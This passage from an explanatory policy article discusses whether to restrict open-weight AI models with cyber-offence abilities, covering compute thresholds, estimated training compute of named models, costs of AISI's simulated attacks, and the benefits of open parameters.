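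Companies with closed models can limit access instead. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the state of the art. OpenAI competes with those models, so his warning needs support from independent tests such as AISI's.

### Thresholds based on training compute

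Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The *Meek Models* paper gives the main thresholds as 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union.

Several leading open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 fall below both thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and DeepSeek V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold. But it scores 126 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, while Kimi K2.5 scores 148. Even gpt-oss-120B, which runs on a 128 GB laptop, scores 141, and it used less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute.

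Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A small model distilled from a large one may need far less compute.

Thresholds are still useful for spotting new abilities. Pilz and colleagues favour overseeing the largest training runs because the most severe risks will probably appear there first, though they expect this to work only "for a time". A government can use a threshold to learn what home machines may be able to do a year or two later, but not to stop them from gaining those abilities. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that limits on exporting AI chips can delay a rival's access to an ability with a fixed ceiling but cannot prevent it.

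### Arguments against restricting open models

One objection is that a home machine can do only a little work at a time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. An RTX 5090 writing 82 tokens a second would take two weeks to write that many, though much of the total is text that the model reads, which goes faster. Running thousands of copies requires a data centre, where a cloud company can monitor customers and shut down harmful use. The largest developers can also run far more copies for defence.

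This argument is strongest for harms that grow with the amount of use, such as mass fraud, and weakest for harms that need only one success. It also depends on cloud companies checking their customers. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Renting is so much cheaper than buying a graphics card that a determined attacker has little reason to wait for a home version. For such an attacker, the important date is when the developer publishes the parameters, unless the hosting companies monitor use.

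There is also little sign so far of widespread harm to individuals. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak reassurance, because the polls covered only a few months and did not survey companies or public services.

Restrictions would also take away the benefits of open models. According to AISI, organisations can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the parameters. Open models also put pressure on the leading companies. These companies struggle to keep a market advantage unless their models improve, according to Epoch AI.

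Whether the spread of powerful models makes the world safer depends partly on the threat. Fogelson and colleagues note that if one badly behaved model can cause a catastrophe, each extra copy adds to the danger. Wide access may help if many well-behaved models can defend against a few bad ones. The case for withholding parameters is strongest for abilities that favour attackers who need to succeed only once, and much weaker for the general writing, coding and research that most people want from a model at home.
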